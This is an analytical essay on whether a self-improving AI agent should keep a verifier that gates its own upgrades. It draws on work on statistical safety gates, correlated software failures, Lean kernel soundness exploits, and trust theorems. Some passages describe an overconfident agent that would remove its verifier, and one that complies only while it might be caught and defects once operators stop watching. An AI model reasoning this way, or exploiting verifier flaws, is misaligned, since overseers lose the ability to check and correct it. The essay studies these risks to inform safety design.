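An agent has a 2% chance of being corrupted. As in the earlier estimate of unreliability, a convincing proposal is good 99.99% of the time if the agent is sound and half the time if it is corrupted. For a single upgrade, the overall probability p that a convincing proposal is good is 0.9899, and the agent should keep the verifier. If the agent treated a thousand upgrades as independent, it would expect to end with 0.8 times its starting value without the verifier and about 19 times that value with it.

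But if the fault is lasting, the expected value without the verifier is about 18,600. A corrupted agent loses everything early on, but it can do so only once, so a 2% chance of corruption reduces the expected value by just 2%, and in the other 98% of cases the gains keep multiplying. An agent that cares only about expected value should then drop the verifier for the series, even though it would keep the verifier for a single upgrade.

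This conclusion depends on the enormous gains at the end. If the agent again has no use for more than ten times its starting value, and it can wait, its expected value is 9.6 without the verifier and 9.9 with it. So believing there is a 2% chance that it has a lasting fault can justify keeping the verifier for a patient agent with a limited goal, but not for one that wants as much as possible by a deadline.

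### Finite risk with endless improvement

The running example's verifier makes mistakes at a constant rate. At p = 0.99, the agent has a 1% chance of ruin over a thousand proposals. Over a million, the verifier would let through about ten bad upgrades on average, and the first would be fatal. To limit the risk of ruin over a long enough series, b has to fall as the series goes on.

Scrivens's joint requirement, finite total risk with no limit on accepted improvements, builds this in. The main theorem concerns verifiers that are statistical classifiers. A classifier measures some features of an upgrade and accepts it if they look more typical of good upgrades than of bad ones. As long as the features of good and bad upgrades overlap, the acceptance rates obey

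TPR ≤ C·δ^β.

The true positive rate (TPR) is a in the running example, and δ is b. The constants C and β depend on how much the features overlap, and β is less than 1.

Suppose the features of both kinds of upgrade follow bell curves of the same width, with averages one standard deviation apart. Then C is about 2.7 and β can be ⅔. If the designer makes δ fall as 1/n², so that its sum over all n is finite, TPR has to fall at least as fast as 1/n^(4/3), so its sum is finite too. The classifier becomes so strict that the expected number of improvements it ever accepts is finite. Scrivens proves the same result for any schedule on which δ falls at least as fast as 1/n^p, with an exponent p above 1.

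There is an exception for risk that falls more slowly. If δ falls as 1/(n ln² n), the total risk is still finite, but the best classifier can in principle go on accepting improvements forever. It accepts them very slowly, because a second theorem limits what any classifier can do in a fixed number of steps. With N steps and a total risk of B, the most that the best classifier can accept is

N·Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ),

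where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x and Δ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. For a million steps, with B = 1 and Δ = 1, this comes to about 87 accepted upgrades, if every proposal is good. A sound verifier that accepts half of the good upgrades would accept 500,000. A total risk of 1 is also generous when one mistake is fatal. If B were 0.01, the formula would allow the classifier only about two.

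The formula also shows that to match the running example, which accepts 30% of good upgrades and only 0.1% of bad ones, a classifier would need the averages for good and bad upgrades to be about 2.6 standard deviations apart. In three simulated robots, Scrivens measured distances between 0.06 and 0.09. At 0.09, a classifier that accepted 0.1% of bad upgrades would accept about 0.13% of good ones, so its acceptance would be almost no evidence that an upgrade was good. A weak verifier as good as the one in the running example probably needs proofs, or much better evidence than these features provide.

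The theorems don't apply if the features perfectly separate good upgrades from bad ones, and they may not apply if upgrades come from a finite list. In a short series, a classifier may accept as many upgrades as the agent needs.

### How far the experiments support the contrast

In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) tested 18 classifiers on changes to a small neural network that steered a simulated robot around obstacles. All of them failed the joint requirement. One had classified all its training examples correctly, yet its false acceptances still added up to 52. Another, which Scrivens retrained every 50 steps, rejected everything after step 42. Many of the classifiers used a fixed standard, so their total risk was bound to grow without limit. Only the theorem shows that tightening the standard wouldn't have let them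 meet the requirement.

The sound verifier in these experiments accepts any change that keeps the network within a certain distance of one already known to be safe. That distance is the safety margin, such as how close the robot comes to an obstacle, divided by the most that the robot's path can shift per unit of change in the network's parameters. No change within this distance can use up the margin. Using proven limits on how far the path can shift, the verifier made no false acceptances in networks of up to 17,408 parameters.

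But the verifier accepted all 500 changes only because they were about 30 times smaller than the ones the classifiers judged. When the changes were as large as those, it accepted none. The comparison of 87 upgrades with 500,000 treats all upgrades as equal, but an agent that gains 1% from each ordinary upgrade might gain much less from each one small enough for the verifier to accept.

Scrivens's remedy is to move in stages. When the agent nears the edge of the ball, a resource-intensive test checks the new network, and the verifier draws a new ball around it. Ten stages improved the robot's performance by about 10%. In the run that Scrivens reports step by step, the safety margin shrank from 0.36 to 0.05, which left less room for later changes. On a simulated arm, the margin grew as the arm improved.

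When Scrivens added obstacles around the arm, one run in five produced 6 false acceptances in 400 checks. There would have been none if the proof's premises had been true, so the program's estimates of the sensitivity for each ball were probably too low.

The guarantee also depends on the quality of the safety test behind it. When Scrivens fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, a test with 10 prompts found no safety violations. A second run, with 50 prompts, failed 20 of its 49 tests, and its final model still did not meet the standard. Scrivens takes this as evidence that the method works with any test of safety. For an agent that doubts its own reasoning, the more important result is that the ball verifier accepted about three quarters of the changes in both runs and did not detect that the first test was too easy.

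### Gathering more evidence as the series goes on

Scrivens's theorem applies to a classifier that gets the same kind and amount of evidence every time. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out that limiting an agent's lifetime risk doesn't by itself stop improvement. They prove that it does stop improvement if there is also a fixed limit on how strongly the fresh evidence from any one test can favour an upgrade. An agent can escape that second limit by collecting more evidence for later upgrades.

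In their scheme, the agent compares each candidate with its current version on fresh test cases and accepts it only if a candidate that was no better would be sufficiently unlikely to get that result. To keep the chance of ever accepting such a candidate below 5%, the agent can allow test number k an error probability of 0.05/(k(k+1)). These probabilities add up to 5% over an endless series of tests. The tests don't have to be independent, as long as each is valid given everything that happened before it.

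The number of comparisons needed grows slowly with the number of upgrades tested. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, a good upgrade raises the average by 0.01, and the agent wants a 30% chance of accepting it, as in the running example. By Wu and colleagues' formula, about 127,000 comparisons are enough for the first test, 441,000 for the thousandth and 752,000 for the millionth. If the agent doesn't add comparisons, its chance of accepting a good upgrade falls quickly. In a simulation with an average gain of 0.1 and at most 512 comparisons per test, that chance was 29% when the allowed error probability was 5%, but it was under 5% at the lower error probability allowed for the tenth test.

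More comparisons help when random variation in the scores makes good and bad upgrades look alike, but not when the score misses what matters. Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee covers improvement on the chosen score and doesn't limit rare catastrophic losses. An upgrade that raises the average score by 0.01 and leaves the agent with worse goals could pass all of these tests.

A designer can also relax the requirement by limiting the expected share of accepted upgrades that are bad, rather than the chance of accepting even one. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) takes this approach. Each accepted upgrade lets the agent take a larger risk on the next test for the same deduction from its error budget. After nine acceptances, a given deduction allows ten times the error probability that it did at the start. This avoids much of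 the paralysis that stricter rules can cause. In the paper's experiments, gates that limited the chance of any error over the whole series accepted almost nothing.

Under further assumptions, including a large supply of test cases, Gao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the agent's final gain. With enough evidence, the agent keeps nearly all the improvement its proposer offers, minus the losses from bad upgrades that get through and from slightly worse ones that the rule tolerates. Their proof requires this tolerance, but small losses can accumulate. With their tolerance of 10 percentage points, five upgrades that each lowered the score by 9 points would lower it by 45 points in total, though none would count as bad. Wu and colleagues note that earlier research on updates to medical software studied this kind of decline as "bio-creep".

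Limiting the share of bad upgrades makes sense when the agent can recover from each bad upgrade. The limit offers little protection in the running example, where an agent that accepted 299 good upgrades and one bad one would lose everything with an error share of only 0.3%.

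## When the verifier fails together with the agent

All the calculations so far assume that the verifier has the same error rates whether the agent reasons well or badly. But an agent keeps a verifier for when its reasoning fails, and whatever misled the agent may mislead the verifier too.

Let c be the chance that whatever made a bad upgrade convincing to the agent also makes the verifier accept it. In the remaining cases the verifier errs at its usual rate b, so overall it accepts a bad upgrade with probability

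c + (1−c)b.

With c = 0.1, the running example's rate of false acceptances rises from 0.1% to 10.1%. Using the verifier was the best policy for p between 0.25 and 0.993, but now it is best only between about 0.971 and 0.992. Below 0.971, never upgrading is better than trusting the verifier. The last two columns of the table give the average result of one proposal with the verifier, as a percentage of the value at stake.

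| Shared cause c | Bad upgrades accepted | Verifier is best for p between | Result at p = 0.9 | Result at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.25 and 0.993 | 0.26 | 0.296 |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.40 and 0.993 | 0.25 | 0.295 |
| 0.01 | 1.1% | 0.79 and 0.993 | 0.16 | 0.286 |
| 0.1 | 10.1% | 0.971 and 0.992 | −0.74 | 0.196 |
| 0.3 | 30.1% | no value | −2.74 | −0.004 |

The agents with the most doubt lose the most. Under the earlier estimate of unreliability, where a corrupted agent was right half the time, any doubt above 1.4% justified keeping the verifier. With c = 0.1, the verifier is the best policy only for doubt between about 1.5% and 5.8%. An agent whose doubt is above that range should stop upgrading.

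Making the verifier stricter in the ordinary way hardly helps. If b fell to zero while c stayed at 0.1, the bottom of the range would move only from 0.9711 to 0.9709. The agent has to reduce c, which it will have trouble even measuring. At p = 0.99, a thousand convincing proposals include about ten bad ones. Even if the verifier rejected all ten, its true rate of false acceptances could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Getting that limit below 1% would take about 300 bad upgrades that had fooled the agent, or some 30,000 convincing proposals. Butler and Finelli similarly conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when failures of safety-critical software have to be extremely rare, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

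### Programs by different authors

Engineers had hoped to make software more reliable by having several people write separate versions of a program and letting the versions vote. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran a million more tests and checked the results against another program that had already been through several million tests.

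The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two of those 1,255 tests, eight programs failed at once.

For an agent with a verifier, the results for particular pairs of programs are more useful than the total. One Virginia program failed on only 0.23% of all the tests. But one of the Irvine programs failed on 97 tests, and the Virginia program failed on 94 of those, so it would have been almost worthless as a check on that Irvine program. Another Irvine program failed on 260 tests, and none of the nine Virginia programs failed on any of them. So c depends on the pair, and the agent can't infer it from the verifier's overall reliability. These figures may overstate the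 danger somewhat, because a single wrong value among 241 outputs counted as a failure. Two programs could fail on the same test and still give different outputs, which a comparison might reveal.

About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which goes wrong when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everybody, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. If testing works like that, running the proposer and the verifier through the same tests would make each more reliable and increase c.

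The experiment used one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that multiple versions are useless. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that the approach is becoming popular again because language models have made extra versions cheap. Versions from a single model probably share more blind spots than the 27 students' versions did. A proposer and a verifier produced by the same training may also share blind spots.

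### A specification that both accept

Two programs that share no mistakes will still fail together if both correctly follow a bad specification. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes an Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in February 2005. The tanks feeding those engines had run dry, though other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and whichever appeared healthier was in charge. The one in charge worked out the right commands but had a fault that prevented it from sending them.

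A simpler device monitored the fuel levels separately, but the aircraft's warning system ignored the device's alarms unless both main computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to the same mistaken idea of what counts as a healthy computer. They suggest a plausible reason for ignoring the simple device: it had less sensor data and would have raised false alarms. An agent reasons in the same way when it overrules its weak verifier because it knows more than the verifier does. After the incident, investigators recommended that the simple device always be able to trigger a warning.

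The proposer and the verifier in the suggester-verifier architecture likewise share a definition of expected utility. For upgrades that score well only because that definition omits something, c is close to 1, however good the logic is. Littlewood and Rushby recommend that a monitor check properties close to the safety of the whole system, since the detailed requirements for its parts are often wrong. For a self-modifying agent, one such property might be that the old version can still replace the upgraded one. A verifier that checked this separately would have some protection against a mistake in the definition of utility.

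### Flaws in the checking program

A proof checker is a program that can itself be wrong, though it seems well protected from the agent's errors because it examines the proof and not the reasoning that led to it. Lean, the proof language behind Amin's tower of interpreters, relies on a kernel that checks every proof. In the summer of 2026, people found several ways to make this widely used checker accept false statements. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers, produced with AI assistance. The kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker in a different programming language.

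The two checkers, the Lean kernel and nanoda, had unrelated bugs, as De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. In certain definitions, the kernel skipped one expression. Nanoda checked that expression, but failed to verify a name in one kind of expression. The false proof used an expression of that kind in the position the kernel skipped, so both checkers accepted it. Two checkers with different bugs can therefore still fail together if somebody or something searches for an input that defeats both.

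At other times the checkers shared a flaw. Lean's release notes for August 2026 describe a false proof that exploited the kernel's test for whether an expression is a proposition, and nanoda accepted this proof too. The notes also describe a flaw that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found with the company's internal models. An OpenAI agent then built two working exploits from it, but nanoda rejected both. In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, showed that a bug outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up text, could make Lean display an absurdly short proof as correct. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found soundness bugs in many proof assistants, not just Lean, and gives Isabelle as an example.

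Most of these flaws would do little harm with an honest proposer. De Moura notes that the July bug could be reached only by sending a definition straight to the kernel, because Lean's normal route catches the error. An honest proposer would almost never hit such a flaw by mistake, so b measured on innocent mistakes would be close to zero. But b could be much higher for a capable proposer that looks for whatever the verifier will accept.

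An agent that writes or repairs its own verifier creates another reason for the two to fail together. Lean4lean, a third checker, had the July bug because it reused that part of the official kernel's design. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests Lean's checkers, warns that lean4lean is "not really an independent implementation". Nanoda once accepted a false proof that came with its own altered rules for arithmetic. This can happen when a checker compares the submitted rules with themselves instead of working out the correct ones, according to the Lean Kernel Arena.

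Testing won't reliably find such errors. Carneiro (2024) observes in *Lean4Lean* that soundness bugs tend to occur where the developer never thought of the possible error, and so never tested for it. If the agent writes both the verifier and its tests, it can overlook the same error in both. Repairs are risky too. In August, Lean's developers had to apply one fix a second time because another file still contained a copy of the faulty code. Letting the agent look for bugs is much safer. If it produces a proof of a contradiction that the verifier accepts, anyone can confirm the bug by running the verifier, without trusting the agent.

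### A thousand attempts against a fixed verifier

If a corrupted proposer submits 1,000 bad candidates and the verifier independently accepts each with probability 0.001, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If each candidate also has an independent chance c = 0.1 of a shared failure, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of a false acceptance, compared with about 1% without shared failures.

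Real attempts are rarely independent. A thousand variations on one bad idea might all fail for the same reason, which would make the risk smaller than 63%, while a proposer that learns from its rejections would make it larger.

Searching through many candidates also distorts the agent's own judgement, even if it submits only the one it rates best. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that an agent that picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even when the estimates are unbiased. The highest estimate tends to belong to an option that the agent has overrated. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is then 0.85 on average.

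If an agent's estimates of its upgrades had errors with a standard deviation of 1% of the value at stake, the best-looking of 1,000 worthless upgrades would seem to be worth about 3.2% on average, more than three times as much as a good upgrade in the running example. The agent can correct for this by moving each estimate toward the usual value of such upgrades. If true values vary about as much as the errors do, it should move each estimate halfway. But to make this correction, the agent has to know roughly how large its errors are, and a corrupted agent may not.

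A separate verifier can help here by making its own estimate of the winning candidate's value, even if it knows nothing about the agent's errors. If its errors are independent of the agent's, its estimate is unbiased, because the agent didn't choose the candidate for looking good to the verifier. If the errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.5, the verifier will estimate the worthless winner's value at about 1.6%. If the agent keeps submitting its next-best candidate until one passes, it selects for the verifier's errors as well as its own.

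### Why a small verifier may be worth its false rejections

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid much of the problem of shared failure when one of two systems is very simple. They started from the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software had no faults. The secondary system does much less, doesn't depend on software, and is simple enough that its designers might have claimed, with some confidence, that it had no design faults.

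The chance that two complex systems, A and B, both fail on the same occasion is not the product of their failure rates, because the occasions that are hard for A may also be hard for B. Littlewood and Rushby replace B's failure rate with the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one possible occasion. Whether B is perfect is fixed by its design. If A's failure rate and B's probability of imperfection are known, a failure of A on one occasion gives no further information about whether B is perfect.

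They then assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The chance that both fail is therefore at most

P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

Nobody knows these two probabilities exactly, and doubts about them can be connected. If A fails in testing, its designers may have misunderstood the requirements for both systems. Littlewood and Rushby represent such doubts with a separate probability C of a common failure, which gives a limit of C + (1−C) × P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect). This has the same form as the calculation with c. With the values they consider plausible (1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for A's failure rate and 1 in 100 for the chance that B is imperfect), the total is about 2 in 100,000, and half of it comes from C.

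In the agent's case, A fails when the proposer puts forward a bad upgrade, and B fails when the verifier accepts it. If the agent is 99% sure that its verifier has no fault that would let a bad upgrade through, and there is no common failure, b is at most 0.01. Using the verifier is then the best policy for p between about 0.77 and 0.993, a far wider range than with c = 0.1.

The advantage grows with the number of attempts. If 0.001 is the chance that the verifier has any fault at all, a proposer with 1,000 bad candidates, or a million, has at most a 0.1% chance of getting one through. If 0.001 is instead a separate chance of error on each candidate, a thousand attempts give the 63% chance above. The advantage also grows over a long series of upgrades. At p = 0.99, a verifier with a separate 1% chance of accepting each bad upgrade leaves the agent with a 9.5% risk of ruin after a thousand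 proposals and almost certain ruin after a million. A verifier with a 1% chance of being imperfect keeps the risk to at most 1% in both cases.

This is a good reason to accept a verifier that is weak because it is small. A larger one would recognize more good upgrades, but it would be much harder to believe it had no faults. The argument doesn't extend to a verifier that is weak because its tests are crude, since nobody expects such tests to be perfect. Littlewood and Rushby also count the simple system's false alarms as a drawback of adding it. In the running example, the false alarms are the 70% of good upgrades that the verifier rejects.

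Lean has a checker much like this. Breitner (2026) wrote a deliberately naive kernel called mini, which declines proofs that it can't handle. In late November 2026, the Lean Kernel Arena was testing dozens of checkers, and mini accepted 105 of its 150 valid proofs and none of its 97 invalid ones. The Arena also reports that mini declined one invalid proof that several earlier versions of the official kernel had accepted.

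A checker can leave features out and still be unsound. The checker vow-lean-kernel also declines whatever it doesn't support, and the Lean Kernel Arena describes it as "sound-by-construction" on what it accepts, but it accepted two of the invalid proofs. Even mini's clean record on 97 tests can't rule out an error rate of 3%, and it is little evidence about bugs that nobody has thought to test for. Stronger evidence has to come from proofs about the checker itself. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) provides such a proof for Milawa, a theorem prover with a small kernel, down to the machine code that runs it. An agent with a verifier like that could reasonably consider a fault in the program very unlikely, and most of the remaining risk would be that the verifier was checking for the wrong thing.

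## When the agent itself would choose to keep the verifier

An agent could have a verifier as well proven as Milawa and still want to remove it. The agent endorses the verifier if its present goals and beliefs would lead it to keep the verifier even when removing it took no effort and nobody would stop or punish the agent. Otherwise, the verifier is a constraint that somebody else has imposed.

The words "at no cost" exclude an agent that leaves the verifier alone only because it might get caught. In the running example, an agent with p = 0.999 expects to gain about 0.6 on its next proposal by going without the verifier. If its operators would shut it down for tampering, and it would then lose everything, it should leave the verifier in place whenever it sees more than a 0.6% chance of getting caught. Until the operators stopped watching, it would behave just like an agent with p = 0.99 that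 keeps the verifier because the verifier is useful.

The test uses the agent's present goals because an agent that judged by the goals it would have afterwards could approve almost any change, as the chess program does when it rewrites its utility function to return 1. The test also uses present beliefs, which can be wrong. A corrupted agent that overrates itself fails the test although it badly needs the verifier, and an agent that has never noticed a failure it shares with the verifier may endorse one that does it no good. So a designer can use endorsement to predict what the agent will try to do about the verifier, but not to judge whether the verifier works.

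At p = 0.99, the verifier is worth about 0.296 per proposal to the agent. A fault that raised the rate of false acceptances from 0.1% to 10% would reduce that value by about 0.1, so the agent has a reason to look for such faults and repair them. At p = 0.999, a fault that made the verifier accept everything would raise the agent's expected result from 0.30 to 0.90, so the agent has no reason of its own to report the fault and some reason to look for others like it.

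*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent has an incentive to modify an enforcement process that stands between it and its goal. This is true of the agent with p = 0.999, but the agent with p = 0.99 gets closer to its goal by keeping its verifier. In *Seeking Collaborators*, an invitation to join research on this subject, Abram Demski argues that people who build an AI that would remove its safety constraints if it could are in effect fighting it, because they must never give it the chance. Demski therefore thinks it wise to choose precautions that the system would itself preserve, even if nobody plans to let it modify itself.

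### An earlier self and a later self

An agent that endorses its verifier today may stop endorsing it later, even if its goals don't change. Suppose the agent expects to consider 1,000 candidate upgrades, of which 100 will be unsound. Its later self will examine them all, approve the 900 sound ones, and catch 90 of the unsound ones but miss the other 10. For simplicity, each candidate is a separate decision, so gains and losses add up.

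If the later self adopts all 910 candidates that convince it, it gains 900 and loses 1,000, an average of −0.1 per candidate. If it adopts only those that the verifier also accepts, it gains 270 and loses about 1, an average of 0.269. The earlier self therefore wants the verifier in place.

Whether the later self agrees depends on how reliable it thinks its own judgment is. Of the candidates that convince it, 900 are good and 10 are bad, so a calibrated later self, whose confidence matches its actual record, puts the odds that a convincing candidate is good at 90 to 1. It would do better without the verifier only if those odds were above about 143 to 1, so it keeps the verifier.

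Now suppose the later self is just as good at spotting unsound upgrades but believes that 99.9% of the candidates that convince it are good (odds of 999 to 1). It calculates that adopting all 910 candidates would yield about 818, and using the verifier only about 273. It therefore removes the verifier and expects to gain 545, although the earlier self estimates that removing it leads to a loss of 369.

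The earlier self has more to gain from the verifier if its later self is overconfident. Without a verifier, a calibrated later self would see that odds of 90 to 1 are too low and stop upgrading, ending with 0. An overconfident one would keep upgrading and lose 100. The verifier improves the result by 269 if the later self is calibrated and by 369 if it is overconfident. But the overconfident self gets this benefit only if it can't remove the verifier.

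A calibrated self needs only the verifier's information, which it will use without being forced to. Making the verdict binding helps only if the later self might ignore it. If the earlier self thinks there is a 5% chance that its later self will be overconfident, and otherwise expects it to be calibrated, making the verifier impossible to remove is worth about 18 over the thousand candidates.

### A theorem about trusting a later self

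Under Demski and colleagues' definition, an agent at one moment trusts an agent at another moment if it doesn't prefer to modify that agent, given the opportunity. Trust therefore depends on which modifications are possible. In this example, if one possible modification is a lock that forces the later self to obey the verifier's rejections, the earlier self trusts a calibrated later self but not an overconfident one.

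Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Such an agent picks the action that it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. In the version called UDT 1.0, the agent responds to an observation o with whichever action a gives the highest value of

E(u | my response to o is a),

where u is utility and E is the expectation according to the agent's original beliefs. The main theorem, Theorem 3, gives five assumptions under which this agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself:

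1. Limited Self-Modification: each self-modifying action changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and the new response is not itself a self-modification.
2. Fine-Grained Fairness: modifying itself is worth exactly as much to the agent as pretending to do so and then giving the new response anyway.
3. Faith in Joint Argmax: the agent expects at least as much utility from "my later response will be whichever one my calculation rates best" as from the best later response it can name now. ("Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option with the highest value.)
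4. Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the later response it rates best on its own is also the one it rates best in combination with its present action.
5. Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0.

The proof compares any self-modifying action with the best ordinary one. Suppose the agent could install a lock that forces it to obey one particular rejection. By Fine-Grained Fairness, installing the lock is worth the same as pretending to install it and obeying the rejection anyway. Pretending and obeying can't be worth more than the best combination of a present action and a later response that the agent can name. By Faith in Joint Argmax, this combination can't be worth more than the best present action followed by whatever the later calculation rates best. By Action Coordination, the later calculation picks the same response that UDT 1.0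 would pick. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent was already certain that it would give that response, so conditioning on it doesn't change the present action's value. The lock is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary action.

This agent only has to predict how its later self will choose, not what it will choose, so the theorem is consistent with the Vingean principle. An agent that meets all five assumptions has no reason to bind its later self to a verifier. It may still consult one, because its later self can use the verdict as information in its calculation.

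Action Coordination rules out a kind of trap that UDT 1.0 can fall into. Suppose somebody asks an agent twice to press a red or a green button, erases its memory in between, and tells it the second time that this is the second try. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If the agent believes it will press red the other time, it does better to press red this time too, even though it would earn more by pressing green both times. An agent in such a trap would have a reason to modify itself even if it calculated perfectly.

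### What fails when the agent doubts its later choices

In the example, suppose the verifier rejects a candidate that the later self finds convincing. The rejection lowers the earlier self's odds that the candidate is good from 90 to 1 to about 63 to 1. Obeying the rejection is worth 0 and overriding it loses about 0.58 on average, so obeying is the best response that the earlier self can name. If there is a 5% chance that the later self will calculate that overriding is better, then "whichever response I calculate to be best" is worth about −0.029. Faith in Joint Argmax requires this value to be at least 0, so the assumption fails and the proof fails at that step. The earlier self should now be willing to give up as much as 0.029 per rejected candidate for a lock.

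So the theorem's assumptions rule out the kind of doubt that makes a binding verifier valuable. Doubt can also violate Knowledge of Decision Procedure, which requires the agent to be certain that it will follow UDT 1.0. An agent that sees a 2% chance that a past upgrade has damaged the procedure itself isn't certain of this, however good the procedure is.

Demski and colleagues consider Faith in Joint Argmax too strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The assumption is also one-sided, because an agent that overestimates its later choices satisfies it as easily as one that estimates them correctly. An overconfident agent can therefore meet all five conditions and trust a later self that doesn't deserve it.

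Limited Self-Modification is a serious restriction too. The theorem doesn't cover removing the verifier, which would change the agent's response to every future rejection, or an ordinary upgrade, which might change far more. Demski and colleagues expect that the restriction can be relaxed considerably, but not completely, because an agent can never finish observing the consequences of a permanent change to itself. A sequel, *Communication & Trust*, drops the assumption that self-modifying actions are a separate class whose effects are certain. According to Demski's *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), the sequel treats every action as having some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. This is closer to the position of an agent that can't tell which of its upgrades are unsound.

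*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* lets the faith assumption fail by some amount ε and shows that this error doesn't grow over the course of the proof, so the agent expects to gain at most ε by modifying itself. Under further assumptions, an agent that makes the same kind of choice many times learns how good its choices are, and the average error shrinks to zero.

This would reassure an agent whose mistakes are small and frequent. It helps much less in the running example, because an average over an endless series gives almost no weight to any single round, and an agent that overrides the wrong rejection gets no further rounds. One version of the result also requires the agent to keep trying every combination of ordinary actions. If overriding a rejection were among them, the agent would sometimes have to adopt upgrades that its verifier had rejected, just to learn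 what happens.

### Whether to defer to one's future beliefs

Suppose the earlier self learns that its later self will be 99.9% confident in some upgrade. It could take this as a reason to be equally confident now, or as a sign that something will go wrong with its judgement. The Reflection principle, which Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, credits to a 1984 paper by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, requires the first response:

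Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r.

Cr₀ is the agent's credence now and Cr₁ is its credence later. An agent that obeys this principle treats its future self as an expert. If it were certain that it would later be 99.9% confident in an upgrade, it would already be 99.9% confident and would see no point in the verifier.

Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, defends a looser version, which requires a person's present opinion to lie within the range of opinions they might come to hold. In his example, a weather forecaster announces one evening that the chance of rain is 50%, although the forecaster's own procedures will bring that figure below 20% by morning whatever data arrive overnight. Those procedures are faulty whether or not it rains. Similarly, if an agent is 98.9% confident in its convincing proposals and certain that any evidence it might get will raise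 this above 99.3%, either it should raise its estimate now or it has reason to distrust how its later self will form opinions.

Critics of Reflection concentrate on cases of distrust. Briggs discusses an example from Christensen about a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who is certain to take the drug tomorrow shouldn't become confident about flying today. Briggs proposes that people should obey Reflection only if they are certain that they will respond correctly to true evidence. Hardly anyone can be certain of that, so Briggs also gives a rule for everyone else:

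Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − Dᵣ.

Here Dᵣ is the amount by which the agent expects its later credence r to exceed what its evidence will support. In one of Briggs's examples, a magician, Persi, is so persuasive that you will fully believe his report of how a fair coin landed. You are 90% certain that Persi knows the result, and if he doesn't, he will guess. If you learn that you will become certain of heads, you should be 95% confident in heads now, because Persi will be right whenever he knows and half the time when he guesses. Dᵣ is therefore 1 − 0.95 = 0.05.

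With this rule, the earlier self can decide when to let its later self remove the verifier. Suppose the later self will be 99.9% confident in a convincing upgrade. The earlier self sees a 50% chance that this confidence is justified and a 50% chance that the right figure is still 98.9%. Dᵣ is then about 0.005, and the earlier self should be about 99.4% confident. That is above the 99.3% threshold, so it should let the later self remove the verifier. If the chance that the confidence is justified were only 30%, the earlier self should be about 99.2% confident and want to keep the verifier. The break-even chance is about 40%, where Dᵣ is about 0.006. An agent should therefore defer to a later self this confident only if it expects that self to be overconfident by less than 0.6 percentage points, a very small margin for judging its own future thinking.

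An agent that doesn't defer to its later self may seem irrational, because somebody could exploit the disagreement. It might pay 0.01 today to lock its verifier and 0.01 tomorrow to unlock it, ending up where it started but 0.02 poorer. Van Fraassen's original argument for Reflection similarly used a series of bets that each look fair when offered but together guarantee a loss. By 1995 van Fraassen no longer wanted to rely on such arguments.

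Briggs argues that bets like these can reveal either incoherence or self-doubt. A person who believes both a claim and its opposite is incoherent, because those beliefs can't both be true, but a person who believes "I hold contradictory beliefs" is only self-doubting and may have excellent evidence for it. Violating Reflection is self-doubt of this kind, and Briggs thinks it is entirely proper when a future failure of reasoning is unavoidable or worth risking. Rescorla adds in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* that the bets guarantee a loss only if the person offering them can identify the agent's exact later credence without ever being mistaken.

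Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, are less lenient. They conclude that an agent is incoherent if it always knows its own credences but is disposed to give up a certainty without good reason. They leave more room for an agent that is unsure of its own credences, provided that those credences also don't reliably determine what it does.

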